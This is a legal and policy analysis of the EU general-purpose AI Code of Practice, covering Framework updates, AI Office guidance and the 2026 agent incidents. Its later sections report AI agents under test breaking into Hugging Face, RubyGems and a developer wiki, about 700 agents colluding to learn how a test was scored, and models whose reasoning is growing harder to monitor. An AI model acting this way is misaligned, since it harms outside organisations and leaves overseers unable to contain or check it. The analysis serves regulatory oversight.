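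If OpenAI's Framework under the Code followed the same practices, the company had a reason to reassess it under each of the chapter's examples, because it was changing how it trained models, had suffered a serious incident, and had made its newest model much stronger at cyber tasks. Measure 1.3 doesn't let a company in that situation wait for the next annual assessment. But the five business days for notifying the AI Office would start only when OpenAI confirmed a new version, so the Office could be left with an old Framework if the rewrite took months. The Office could still ask for information, and the separate deadlines for reporting incidents would still apply.

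OpenAI's response to Astra broadly fits Measure 4.2, which applies during development and also covers risks that a company can foresee. OpenAI partially paused work and added safeguards without waiting for a final classification. However, the measure doesn't specify how long a pause should last, and the company could resume as soon as it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Two weeks might be long enough to install a monitoring system, but it is a short time to learn whether the system catches a model that tries to avoid it.

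The lack of monitoring before the breach is harder to reconcile with the measure. A company that lets an agent run without supervision has presumably either decided that the agent can't do much harm or made no decision at all. OpenAI hasn't explained in its published statements which happened, and making no decision would be the more serious failure under the Code.

### Who interprets a company's own rules

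Before August, critics had already accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework. In February, safety experts claimed that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" in cyber capability, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) revisited the dispute in July. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seemed to meet OpenAI's condition.

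OpenAI's reading in February may have been correct, since a company can sensibly require more safeguards when two dangerous abilities occur together. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met its condition. The chapter's requirement to record every departure from a Framework doesn't solve this problem, because a company that believes its rule didn't apply has no departure to record. The AI Office would have to examine the evaluation of the model's independence as well as the recorded departures.

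A new Preparedness Framework could settle the argument by requiring protection against misalignment for every model with high cyber capability, or by setting a much higher bar for how independently a model must be able to act before that protection is required. Either rule would be clearer than the old text, but only the first would be safer.

### Whether self-updating can lower protection

Measure 1.3 does not require updates to make a Framework stricter, and there are good reasons to allow some loosening. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It explained in its changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests when they should have been improving them. Testing less often may therefore have produced better information. Anthropic also dropped precise figures for testing, such as spending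 1% of computing power on elicitation, because new research could make them outdated.

Anthropic's update of May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, is more debatable. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this level had to resist, arguing that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users getting around the safeguards than from a stolen model. The Code limits this kind of change, because a signatory's Security Goal must cover insider threats, which the glossary defines to include senior managers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. Anthropic could still make its argument about how much protection was proportionate, but a Framework under the Code couldn't leave such people out of its goal.

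Several other provisions limit how far a company can weaken its Framework. The Framework must remain state of the art, cover the four specified risks and include a risk tier that the model hasn't reached. The company must also give the AI Office its reasons for each change.

These provisions leave one important gap. Suppose a company's third cyber tier covers models that can break into a well-defended network, and the company has promised not to release such a model without new safeguards. Its latest model succeeds in some tests. The company could redefine the tier to cover only models that can do this reliably and without help, put the model in the second tier, and release it with the old safeguards. Its tiers would still be measurable, and the model would still not have reached one of them. The AI Office could object that the new definition no longer kept the risk acceptable, but it might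 see the change only after the company had adopted it.

According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, an earlier update of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's 2026 policy now also makes its promise to delay depend on competitors. If both companies wrote these conditions into their Frameworks under the Code, the AI Office would find it harder to show that a stricter approach was best practice, and would have to rely more on outside research and the wording of Measure 4.2.

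Frequent updates make supervision harder even when most are improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, lists five versions since 24 February, an average of about one every five weeks. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for the smaller updates from 3.1 to 3.3 but lists none for version 3.0. The changelog calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. A table of old and new promises would be readable even if a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not be. When a company changes its official Framework, Measure 1.3 requires more than a one-line changelog entry, because the changelog must describe how and why the document changed.

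A revised Code could treat stricter and looser updates differently. A company could still adopt stricter rules at once and notify the AI Office within five business days, as it does now. If an update raised a risk tier, removed a safeguard or narrowed the company's promise not to proceed, the company would have to notify the Office 20 business days before the update took effect. The Office would have time to object but no veto. Companies would rightly complain that some changes are hard to classify, since replacing one safeguard with another can reduce one risk and increase a different one, but they could notify the Office early in doubtful cases. A month's delay would do little harm if the new rule was sound, and a company that couldn't wait that long to relax its safety rules would probably have a model ready for release.

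## AI Office guidance as an alternative to revision

The AI Office can publish guidance on the Code's existing text as soon as it is ready, so it can change what it expects of signatories without asking them to sign anything. Guidance is one of three mechanisms in the drafters' update plan, and they counted on it to keep the Code current between reviews. It can do so only if companies have a reason to follow it and the Office uses it to explain their commitments without adding new ones.

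### How guidance reaches companies that have signed nothing new

The reason to follow AI Office guidance is in the ninth recital of the safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Signatories recognise there that they should read the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The word "any" is broad enough to include future guidance, so a company that signed in July 2025 accepted that guidance issued later could affect the meaning of its commitments.

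If the Office published guidance in March 2027 on how often to test a model during development, each signatory would compare the guidance with its own Framework. A company whose Framework fell short would update it and notify the Office. The Office could ask a company that made no changes why its own interpretation was still sound.

The recital also calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Measure 1.2, for example, requires brief evaluations, such as automated tests, at "appropriate trigger points", which a company may define by time, computing power, user access or other criteria. A company could tie its only trigger to the computing power used in training, then give the finished model new tools that make it more dangerous without setting off a test. That might satisfy this part of the measure if it is read literally, but a trigger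 that misses a foreseeable jump in risk isn't appropriate given the measure's aim. The Office could explain this in guidance without changing the Code. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, welcomes the link between individual measures and an overall aim because it makes each measure harder to game.

Like recitals in EU legislation, this one presumably can't override the measures. Terms defined in the chapter's glossary keep those definitions, so the Office couldn't redefine "state of the art" through guidance. The promise also covers only the safety and security chapter, although the Commission's FAQ lets the Office clarify concepts relevant to the whole Code.

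Guidance on the Act can matter just as much to companies that haven't signed the Code. The Commission's guidelines explain key concepts, including which models count as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a model for protein biology, suggests that the Commission could remove the guidelines' language requirement or add a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one specialised field. The guidelines are non-binding, so the Commission could do this on its own. ESM3's developer could then face the duties of a general-purpose model provider without any change to the Act or the Code.

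### The report on Commitment 8

The European Commission's report of 28 October 2026 on Commitment 8 is the best available example of detailed explanation. Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities, and Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture, in which those people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. The report covers all three measures but concentrates on 8.1, which most needs clarification.

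The catalogue of the EU Publications Office, which published the report, lists the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department that includes the AI Office, as the only author. That makes the report an official publication, but its status as guidance is less clear. Its abstract presents the research question of how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It describes the results as practical recommendations and doesn't call the report guidance. The report also interprets the Code, whereas the recital refers to guidance "on the AI Act".

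A signatory could therefore argue that it never agreed to read Commitment 8 in accordance with this report. The AI Office could reasonably answer that the chapter exists to spell out Article 55, so explaining Commitment 8 also explains one way to comply with that article. But companies shouldn't have to argue about this. A sentence at the front of each document, stating whether the Office considers it guidance under the recital, would settle the question.

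The report's legal analysis considers the ordinary meaning of a provision's words, then its surrounding text and related law, then its purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means that a rule should not demand more than its aim requires, and *effet utile* means that a provision should have a practical effect.

These methods could help decide, for example, whether the executive who owns a model's risk may also be in charge of assurance. Measure 8.1 names ownership and assurance separately, which suggests two people. The surrounding text supports this reading, because an executive judging their own work would find it hard to take the balanced approach in Measure 8.3. The purpose also supports it, since a company is more likely to overlook a failure if the person who caused it does the checking. Proportionality might still let a company with 30 employees combine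 the roles if an outside auditor reviewed the results.

The detailed checklist applies only to Measure 8.1. Items based on the legal analysis spell out what signatories have already accepted. Items based on practice in other safety-critical industries are easier to challenge, because signatories did not agree to organise themselves like companies in those industries. The report responds that the measures already reflect those practices. This is convincing when a practice helps to explain a word in the measure, but less so when the measure doesn't mention anything similar.

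The checklist also can't replace a test already in the Code. Measure 8.1 lists conditions under which the Code presumes that a signatory has fulfilled the measure. One is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. A checklist can help a company decide whether it meets these conditions, but a company that met them all and skipped a checklist item would still have a strong claim to have kept its commitment.

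The report's timing also gives reason to doubt that guidance is always faster than revision. The report came out more than fifteen months after the Code, longer than the Code took to draft and approve, and two months after the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. The Commission may have started the report late, but it has missed deadlines for other guidance too. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported that the Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk.

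The report covers who should oversee a risk, a question that changes little when models become better at hacking. It is therefore good evidence that guidance can clarify vague wording, but poor evidence that guidance can keep up with new capabilities. Guidance on testing AI agents would be better evidence of whether it can. No companion report on any of the other eleven commitments had been found by early December 2026.

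### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also explains the Code in meetings of the Signatory Taskforce, which it announced on 2 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Office chairs the Taskforce, and any signatory may join. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most have done so. The Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more on its own initiative or when members ask.

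Members discuss how to apply the Code, along with new research and technical developments that affect it. They may comment on guidance documents and hear from outside parties, and the Office may tell them what it expects. The Office has published the rules of procedure and a list of members. It has also promised to register meetings and publish short summaries that leave out commercially confidential information.

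According to Werner, the Taskforce gives its input on guidance without prejudice to the Office's formal public consultations. The Office therefore can't replace a public consultation with a discussion with companies. However, this condition doesn't specify which guidance needs a consultation. If the Office decided that a document was too minor for one, the companies that had to follow it might be the only ones to comment.

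Part of the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, concerned Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter, under which signatories give rightsholders information about their web crawlers. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Office reviewed what the measure requires, including a way for rightsholders to receive automatic notice when the information changes. The Office was explaining a duty that signatories already had.

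The Office also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which let a company change the approach to safety in its Framework when competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put similar conditions in their voluntary policies. According to CADE, the Office stressed that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

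That may be more lenient than Measure 4.2, even though it sounds strict, because the measure makes no exception for companies whose competitors are careless. If the Office now accepts an exception in rare cases, it has loosened the measure. The signatories in the meeting would have had little reason to object, and the civil society groups that might have objected aren't members. The published accounts don't define what counts as exceptional, so a company could rely on its own memory of the discussion.

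It is also unclear whether a remark in a meeting is "guidance" that signatories must follow under the recital. The safer rule would count only written, published documents. Otherwise a Taskforce member could know more about its duties than a signatory that chose not to join.

### Whether guidance makes the Code less certain

Legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, requires rules to be clear and precise and their application to be foreseeable, so that people can know their duties and plan for them. It matters most when breaking a rule can lead to a fine. The Code isn't legislation, but as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out, the Act makes codes part of enforcement because the Commission considers the commitments companies have made in them. The exact meaning of a commitment can therefore affect the fine a company pays.

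The Commission has also encouraged companies to sign by promising certainty. Its page about the Code says signatories will have "more legal certainty" than if they proved compliance in another way, and its invitation to sign promised "greater predictability". A provider that signed for that reason could fairly complain if the Office then kept changing its interpretation of the text. New tests take time to build, and security work may involve new buildings and staff. *The EU Code of Practice* is hopeful about the Code's effects but still warns that companies can't change their practices overnight. A company that rejected an interpretation entirely would have to withdraw from the Code, or follow its own reading and risk a dispute.

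Providers never had complete certainty, though, because adherence to the Code can't discharge a legal duty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Much of the Code's wording is also too vague for companies to predict from the text alone how it will be applied. Before the Commitment 8 report, for example, a company couldn't tell from Measure 8.1 whether the AI Office would accept its arrangements. When a stable text leaves companies uncertain, good guidance makes its application easier to foresee.

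The AI Office also needs a fixed standard, because it has to treat companies in similar positions alike and any fine it imposes must hold up if challenged in court. To defend a fine, it must show what it required on the date of the alleged breach. If the Office had changed its advice on testing agents in January, March and May, it would have to work out which advice applied to a model that a company had tested in February and released in April. With 22 signatories and a small staff, that could take up time the Office needs for examining the models.

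Published guidance also binds the Office to some extent. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 judgment about fines for a cartel of pipe makers, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission couldn't depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. If a company follows every item on a Commission checklist, the Office will find it hard to argue that the company did too little. This helps companies, but it is dangerous when guidance is outdated. For example, a checklist for testing a single agent could protect a company that ignored the risks of hundreds of agents working together.

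One safety argument for fast guidance is that AI changes too quickly for a review every two years to keep up. If researchers discover that models can recognise a standard test and behave better during it, the Office shouldn't have to wait until 2027 to say the test is no longer reliable. Prompt guidance might cost a signatory that had relied on the test money, but waiting could expose the public to a dangerous model that had passed it.

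This argument is strongest for evaluation methods, where signatories already know that the standard will rise and the Office can use guidance to tell them all at once when it has. The case for speed is much weaker for a company's organisation or buildings, which are expensive to change and don't become unsafe because of one new research paper. The Office should therefore be willing to publish guidance on testing quickly and allow much more time on governance and physical security. It should also correct its testing guidance as readily as it issues it, since outdated advice may be worse than none.

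### Where explanation ends and a new commitment begins

A code and guidance have different functions. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes the separate code on labelling AI-generated content as a voluntary compliance tool and the related guidelines as interpretation of the legal obligations. For the general-purpose Code, the recital makes this distinction less sharp because signatories have agreed in advance to accept interpretation, though not everything the AI Office might label as such.

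Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to support its estimate of when it will reach a new risk tier with justifications, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties", but lets it choose whether to take into account forecasts made with other providers.

Suppose a company writes that it expects to reach its next cyber tier "not before 2029" and gives no reasons. The AI Office could issue guidance explaining that a date alone is insufficient and that companies should also describe, for instance, how much computing power they expect to use and what could lead them to reach the tier sooner. This would mean more work for a company that had given only a date, but the guidance would only explain what its existing promise to supply assumptions and uncertainties involved.

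The Office would need a revision to require all signatories to produce a joint forecast every six months. The measure permits companies to use shared forecasts, and guidance requiring a joint one would turn that permission into a duty and add a deadline that isn't in the text. The requirement might be an excellent idea, and it would serve the chapter's purpose. The Office could recommend a joint forecast in the meantime.

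Guidance should count as explaining an existing commitment, rather than adding a new one, if a careful reading of the measure's words in light of the chapter's purpose can support the requirement. Guidance may choose between two plausible readings, but it goes too far if it removes a choice that the text expressly gives companies, or adds a number or procedure with no basis in the text. The amount of work it creates doesn't decide the matter. An expensive test could be a legitimate explanation of what "state-of-the-art" evaluation requires, while a short form that nobody agreed to complete would be a new commitment.

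The phrase "appropriate resources" in Measure 8.2 might support guidance that a safety team needs enough computing power to test a model properly. It would be much harder to base a rule on that phrase requiring every company to use 5% of its computing power for safety. The Office could still publish 5% as an example of a level it would normally accept, and let companies use less if they could show that it was enough. This would give companies a useful figure while keeping the flexibility they signed up to.

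### Safeguards for companies and the public

Four safeguards would make guidance easier to predict. Each exists only in part.

| Safeguard | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | The AI Office has formal consultation processes, and the Taskforce doesn't replace them | A rule on which guidance needs a consultation |
| Notice period | The Office promised to treat companies that had just signed as acting in good faith | A similar promise for companies adapting to new guidance |
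| Version numbers | Signatories must number and date each version of their Framework and keep a changelog | The same requirement for the Office's guidance |
| No retroactive effect | General principles of EU law give some protection | A start date in each document, with a rule for tests already under way |

The last safeguard has limits. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court allowed the Commission to apply stricter guidelines on fines to conduct that predated them, because the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change. The Commission could make a similar argument about the Code, since signatories agreed to read the chapter in accordance with "any" guidance and so knew that more might come. A start date in the guidance would protect signatories better than the general principle.

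Together, these safeguards need not take long. The Office could publish draft guidance on testing agents on 1 February, accept comments from anyone for four weeks, and issue version 1.0 on 1 April for tests that begin after 1 May. A company that had finished testing in April could keep its results unless the Office identified a specific danger. If the Office later found a mistake, it could publish version 1.1 with a list of changes, so everyone could see which advice had applied on a given day. If a threat were urgent, the Office could skip the notice period, explain why, and consult afterwards.

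Consultation would sometimes slow the Office down, and large companies can usually send more comments than researchers or small charities. These are reasons to keep consultations short and publish the responses, but not good reasons to rely on the Taskforce, which includes large companies but not most of their critics. Public comment is especially important when the Office proposes to loosen a measure, since signatories are unlikely to object to lighter duties for themselves.

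The Office should also give each document on testing a review date, perhaps six months after publication. If the Office did nothing by then, the document would lapse, and companies would go back to justifying their methods under the Code's own wording. They would lose some certainty, but no company could defend itself with an old checklist just because the Office had been too busy to replace it.

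## The cyber and agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the 2025 text

In 2026, AI models became much better at hacking, agents under test broke into other organisations' systems, and the Commission began asking about reports that new models were harder to monitor. Signatories could only apply the July 2025 wording of the safety and security chapter, which predates these events and fits some of them much better than others.

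### A model beyond the reach of its tests

In the November 2026 open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners argued that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had become dangerously capable of cyberattacks. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

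METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the result doesn't show how large the jump was. METR also measures long technical tasks in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked at cyber tasks directly in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and found that progress was faster than the earlier trend.

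Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI could produce a working attack on a software flaw in minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. By comparison, she said, a major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market.

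The chapter handles this development well. Its definition of cyber offence already includes automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the generation of attacks, so every signatory had to assess Mythos-like abilities before such a model existed. Measure 4.1 also requires companies to always have at least one risk tier beyond what the model has reached. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI uses the same levels in its Framework under the Code, it now has to define a higher one.

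The text is less helpful when a model does so well that the tests can't find its limit. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, but doesn't specify its size. The AI Office could issue guidance that a company should treat a model that exceeds its best test as having reached the next tier, unless other evidence shows it hasn't. This would be one reasonable interpretation of an existing commitment, so it would not require revising the Code.

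Virkkunen's price comparison exposes an ambiguity in Commitment 6, on security. The weakest outside attacker that a company must plan for is comparable to ten experienced professionals and has up to €1 million to spend. In 2025 those two descriptions were roughly equivalent. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, €1 million may buy the work of far more than ten people, and a company could choose whichever description costs less to comply with. Guidance could settle which one applies, but a new figure would require revising the Code.

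### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

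Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* also names Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

The Hugging Face breach falls under two of the specified systemic risks, loss of control and cyber offence. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition of cyber offence emphasises malicious people who use a model, and no person ordered this attack, but the definition also includes a large increase in the impact of offensive cyber operations. The chapter lists collusion between models and "lawlessness" among the possible sources of systemic risk,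 so signatories had reason to consider agents working together.

The duties to assess and reduce these risks also apply during development. Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to assess its model continuously throughout its lifecycle, and Measure 4.2 allows development to continue only if the risk is acceptable. A company that gives hundreds of agents powerful tools without considering what they might do outside the test can hardly claim to have followed either measure.

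The provisions on safeguards are weaker because they separate safety from security. Commitment 6 protects a model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The security appendix lists sandboxes, which are closed environments for running a model, as a way to stop a model from copying its own parameters out of the company. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do their damage without their parameters being moved.

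Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, covers harm to others and applies during development. Its examples include filtered training data, refusals, and gradual release to users, but none concerns containing a model during testing. The list is not exhaustive, so the AI Office could explain that adequate containment is an "appropriate" mitigation for a model with strong cyber abilities. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company had fixed its safety problems.

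The Code would need a revision to require companies to monitor highly capable agents in every test, even though OpenAI has now adopted such monitoring for its most capable training runs under its own rewritten rules. Measure 3.5 concerns monitoring after release, a period that the glossary defines as starting when the company places the model on the market. Measure 5.1 lists monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, so guidance could identify cases in which a company should watch its agents during tests. But a duty to do so in every test would remove a choice that the text leaves to companies.

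### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read these steps, often with the help of another model, to catch an agent that is planning something it shouldn't. The method fails if the steps become unreadable or no longer reflect what the model is doing.

The evidence for this development is thinner than for the other two. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. This official attention shows that the concern is serious, but not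 how much monitoring has already deteriorated or whether every developer faces the same problem.

The drafters anticipated the problem in several places. Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to explain material changes in the risk landscape, such as a chain of thought that is less legible to people. Measure 3.5 mentions monitoring hidden chains of thought and gives independent evaluators access to them where available. The glossary treats legible and representative reasoning as one way to show that a test is sound.

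These provisions all concern information or offer examples, and none sets a minimum level of readability that a model's reasoning must meet before release. A company could satisfy Measure 7.5 just by telling the AI Office that nobody can follow its new model's reasoning.

The company would still have to justify the release. Suppose it had argued that its agents were safe because a second model read their reasoning and stopped them when necessary. If the next agent reasons in a form the second model can't interpret, that argument no longer holds. The company then needs either other evidence, such as a record of the agent's actions, or a wider safety margin. If the risk is still not acceptable, Measure 4.2 prevents the company from proceeding.

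The best response for now is probably guidance from the AI Office on what evidence it expects when a company loses a monitoring method that its safety case relied on. New text could go further and prohibit the release of powerful agents whose reasoning nobody can read, which would stop companies from giving up a valuable safeguard to make models cheaper or faster. However, readable reasoning can still be misleading, and a fixed rule might exclude a design that developers could monitor better by other means. The research doesn't yet support a threshold that the Office could defend for two years.

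The timing of reports is a separate weakness. The Office receives a Model Report when the company places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. If a company trains a model with unreadable reasoning and uses it internally for six months, the Office may not learn of it through Measure 7.5 during that time.

### Which commitments apply before release

Some commitments apply more clearly than others to a model that is still in the laboratory. The table follows the chapter's wording, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

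| Provision | What the signatory does | Does it apply before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.2 | Assesses risk at chosen trigger points | Yes, along the entire model lifecycle |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceeds only if the risks are acceptable | Yes, because it covers development |
| Commitment 5 | Adds safety mitigations | Yes, along the entire lifecycle |
| Commitment 6 | Protects the model and its infrastructure | Yes, unless a more capable model is available to download |
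| Measure 3.5 | Monitors the model in use | No. It begins when the model reaches the market |
| Commitment 7 | Sends a Model Report | The company prepares it beforehand but need not send it until release |
| Commitment 9 | Tracks and reports serious incidents | Yes, on its wording |

Under Commitment 9, signatories track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter's first recital states that the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market. The reporting deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved, whether or not the model was on the market. One of the listed incidents, a model copying its own parameters out of the company, could easily happen before release.

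Signatories have therefore promised to report incidents in testing, but it is less certain that the AI Act obliges them to. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it is placed on the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market, which makes it hard to say how the Act applies to incidents with unreleased models.

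Article 55, however, suggests that the AI Act covers at least some of what happens before a model's release. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

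Under the broader explanation, a company breaks the rules if it runs a dangerous test without assessing the risk, even if nothing goes wrong. Under the narrower one, its duties begin only with the escape, after the best opportunity to prevent the harm has passed. A company that wanted to know in advance whether the Office could examine its test environment would get a different answer under each explanation.

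The narrower explanation is easier to defend for incident reporting, because the exemption protects research, and an attack on another company's working systems is no longer only research, whatever its developer intended. A near miss that never left the laboratory is harder to bring within the Act. The exemption also offers little help if the model being tested is already on the market, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before that point. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, so the answer might differ for each.

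A revision of the Code couldn't settle this dispute. Signing the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so if a court decided that Article 55 didn't cover testing, a clearer Commitment 9 would be only a voluntary promise. Legislators would have to amend the Act to make it binding.

### What the companies reported

Even where the duty applies, companies and officials may disagree about which incidents count as serious. The 2026 incidents produced reports of different kinds.

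In May, OpenAI's systems got into RubyGems, which distributes Ruby software. Ruby Central, which runs the site, closed it to new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times. OpenAI said its systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

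OpenAI filed a report about agent activity on a German wiki for software developers. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when the Commission received the report.

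Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that, according to officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had privately briefed the Commission on the July incidents before the news became public.

It isn't obvious why the wiki incident warranted a formal report and the RubyGems incident didn't. The published facts about RubyGems seem at least as serious, although they don't show how many of the malicious files came from OpenAI's agents. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

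The Code is also unclear about which cybersecurity breaches companies must report. Measure 9.3 sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. But the chapter's glossary gives priority to the definitions in Article 3 of the Act, which defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of those harms. That reading is probably wrong, because it would leave the five-day category with little purpose, but a company might still rely on it in good faith. The AI Office could remove the doubt with a page of guidance and examples.

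Guidance could not fix the deadline's starting point, which depends on when a company suspects that its systems were involved. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face on 20 July, so if it had no reasonable suspicion earlier, its first report was due by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. The delay could be months in the RubyGems case, because if OpenAI learned only in September that its systems had been involved in May, its five days began in September. A company that doesn't watch its agents closely therefore gets more time to report, and since Measure 3.5 doesn't require monitoring before release, the Code does little to discourage this.

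Virkkunen gave journalists in Lisbon a similar account. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission received incident reports but had no overall picture, partly because companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

The incident reports are hard to combine into an overall picture. Under Measure 9.2, companies report the dates, harm, victims and chain of events in each case, but they don't have to give a yearly total or the number of incidents that affected the EU. Near misses appear only as patterns connected to a serious incident, so a company need not separately report an agent that escaped and caused no serious harm. Counting such escapes would help the Office notice a trend before somebody is hurt, but requiring every signatory to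 report them would need new text. The drafters would have to define an escape narrowly enough that companies didn't report every failed network request.

### The supervisor's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives a later date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, which supports Mätzler's date. According to Mätzler, each was titled "Simple request for information", which he thought understated its demands.

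Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions to providers of the most advanced models included whether they ran models in environments the models couldn't break out of. So the Office was already asking about containment, which the Code mentions only in connection with self-copying. Constantin also relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier voluntarily supplied documents that the Office found insufficient.

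On 6 November the Office sent those two companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes made since. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources in December as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the dispute about the exemption public. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

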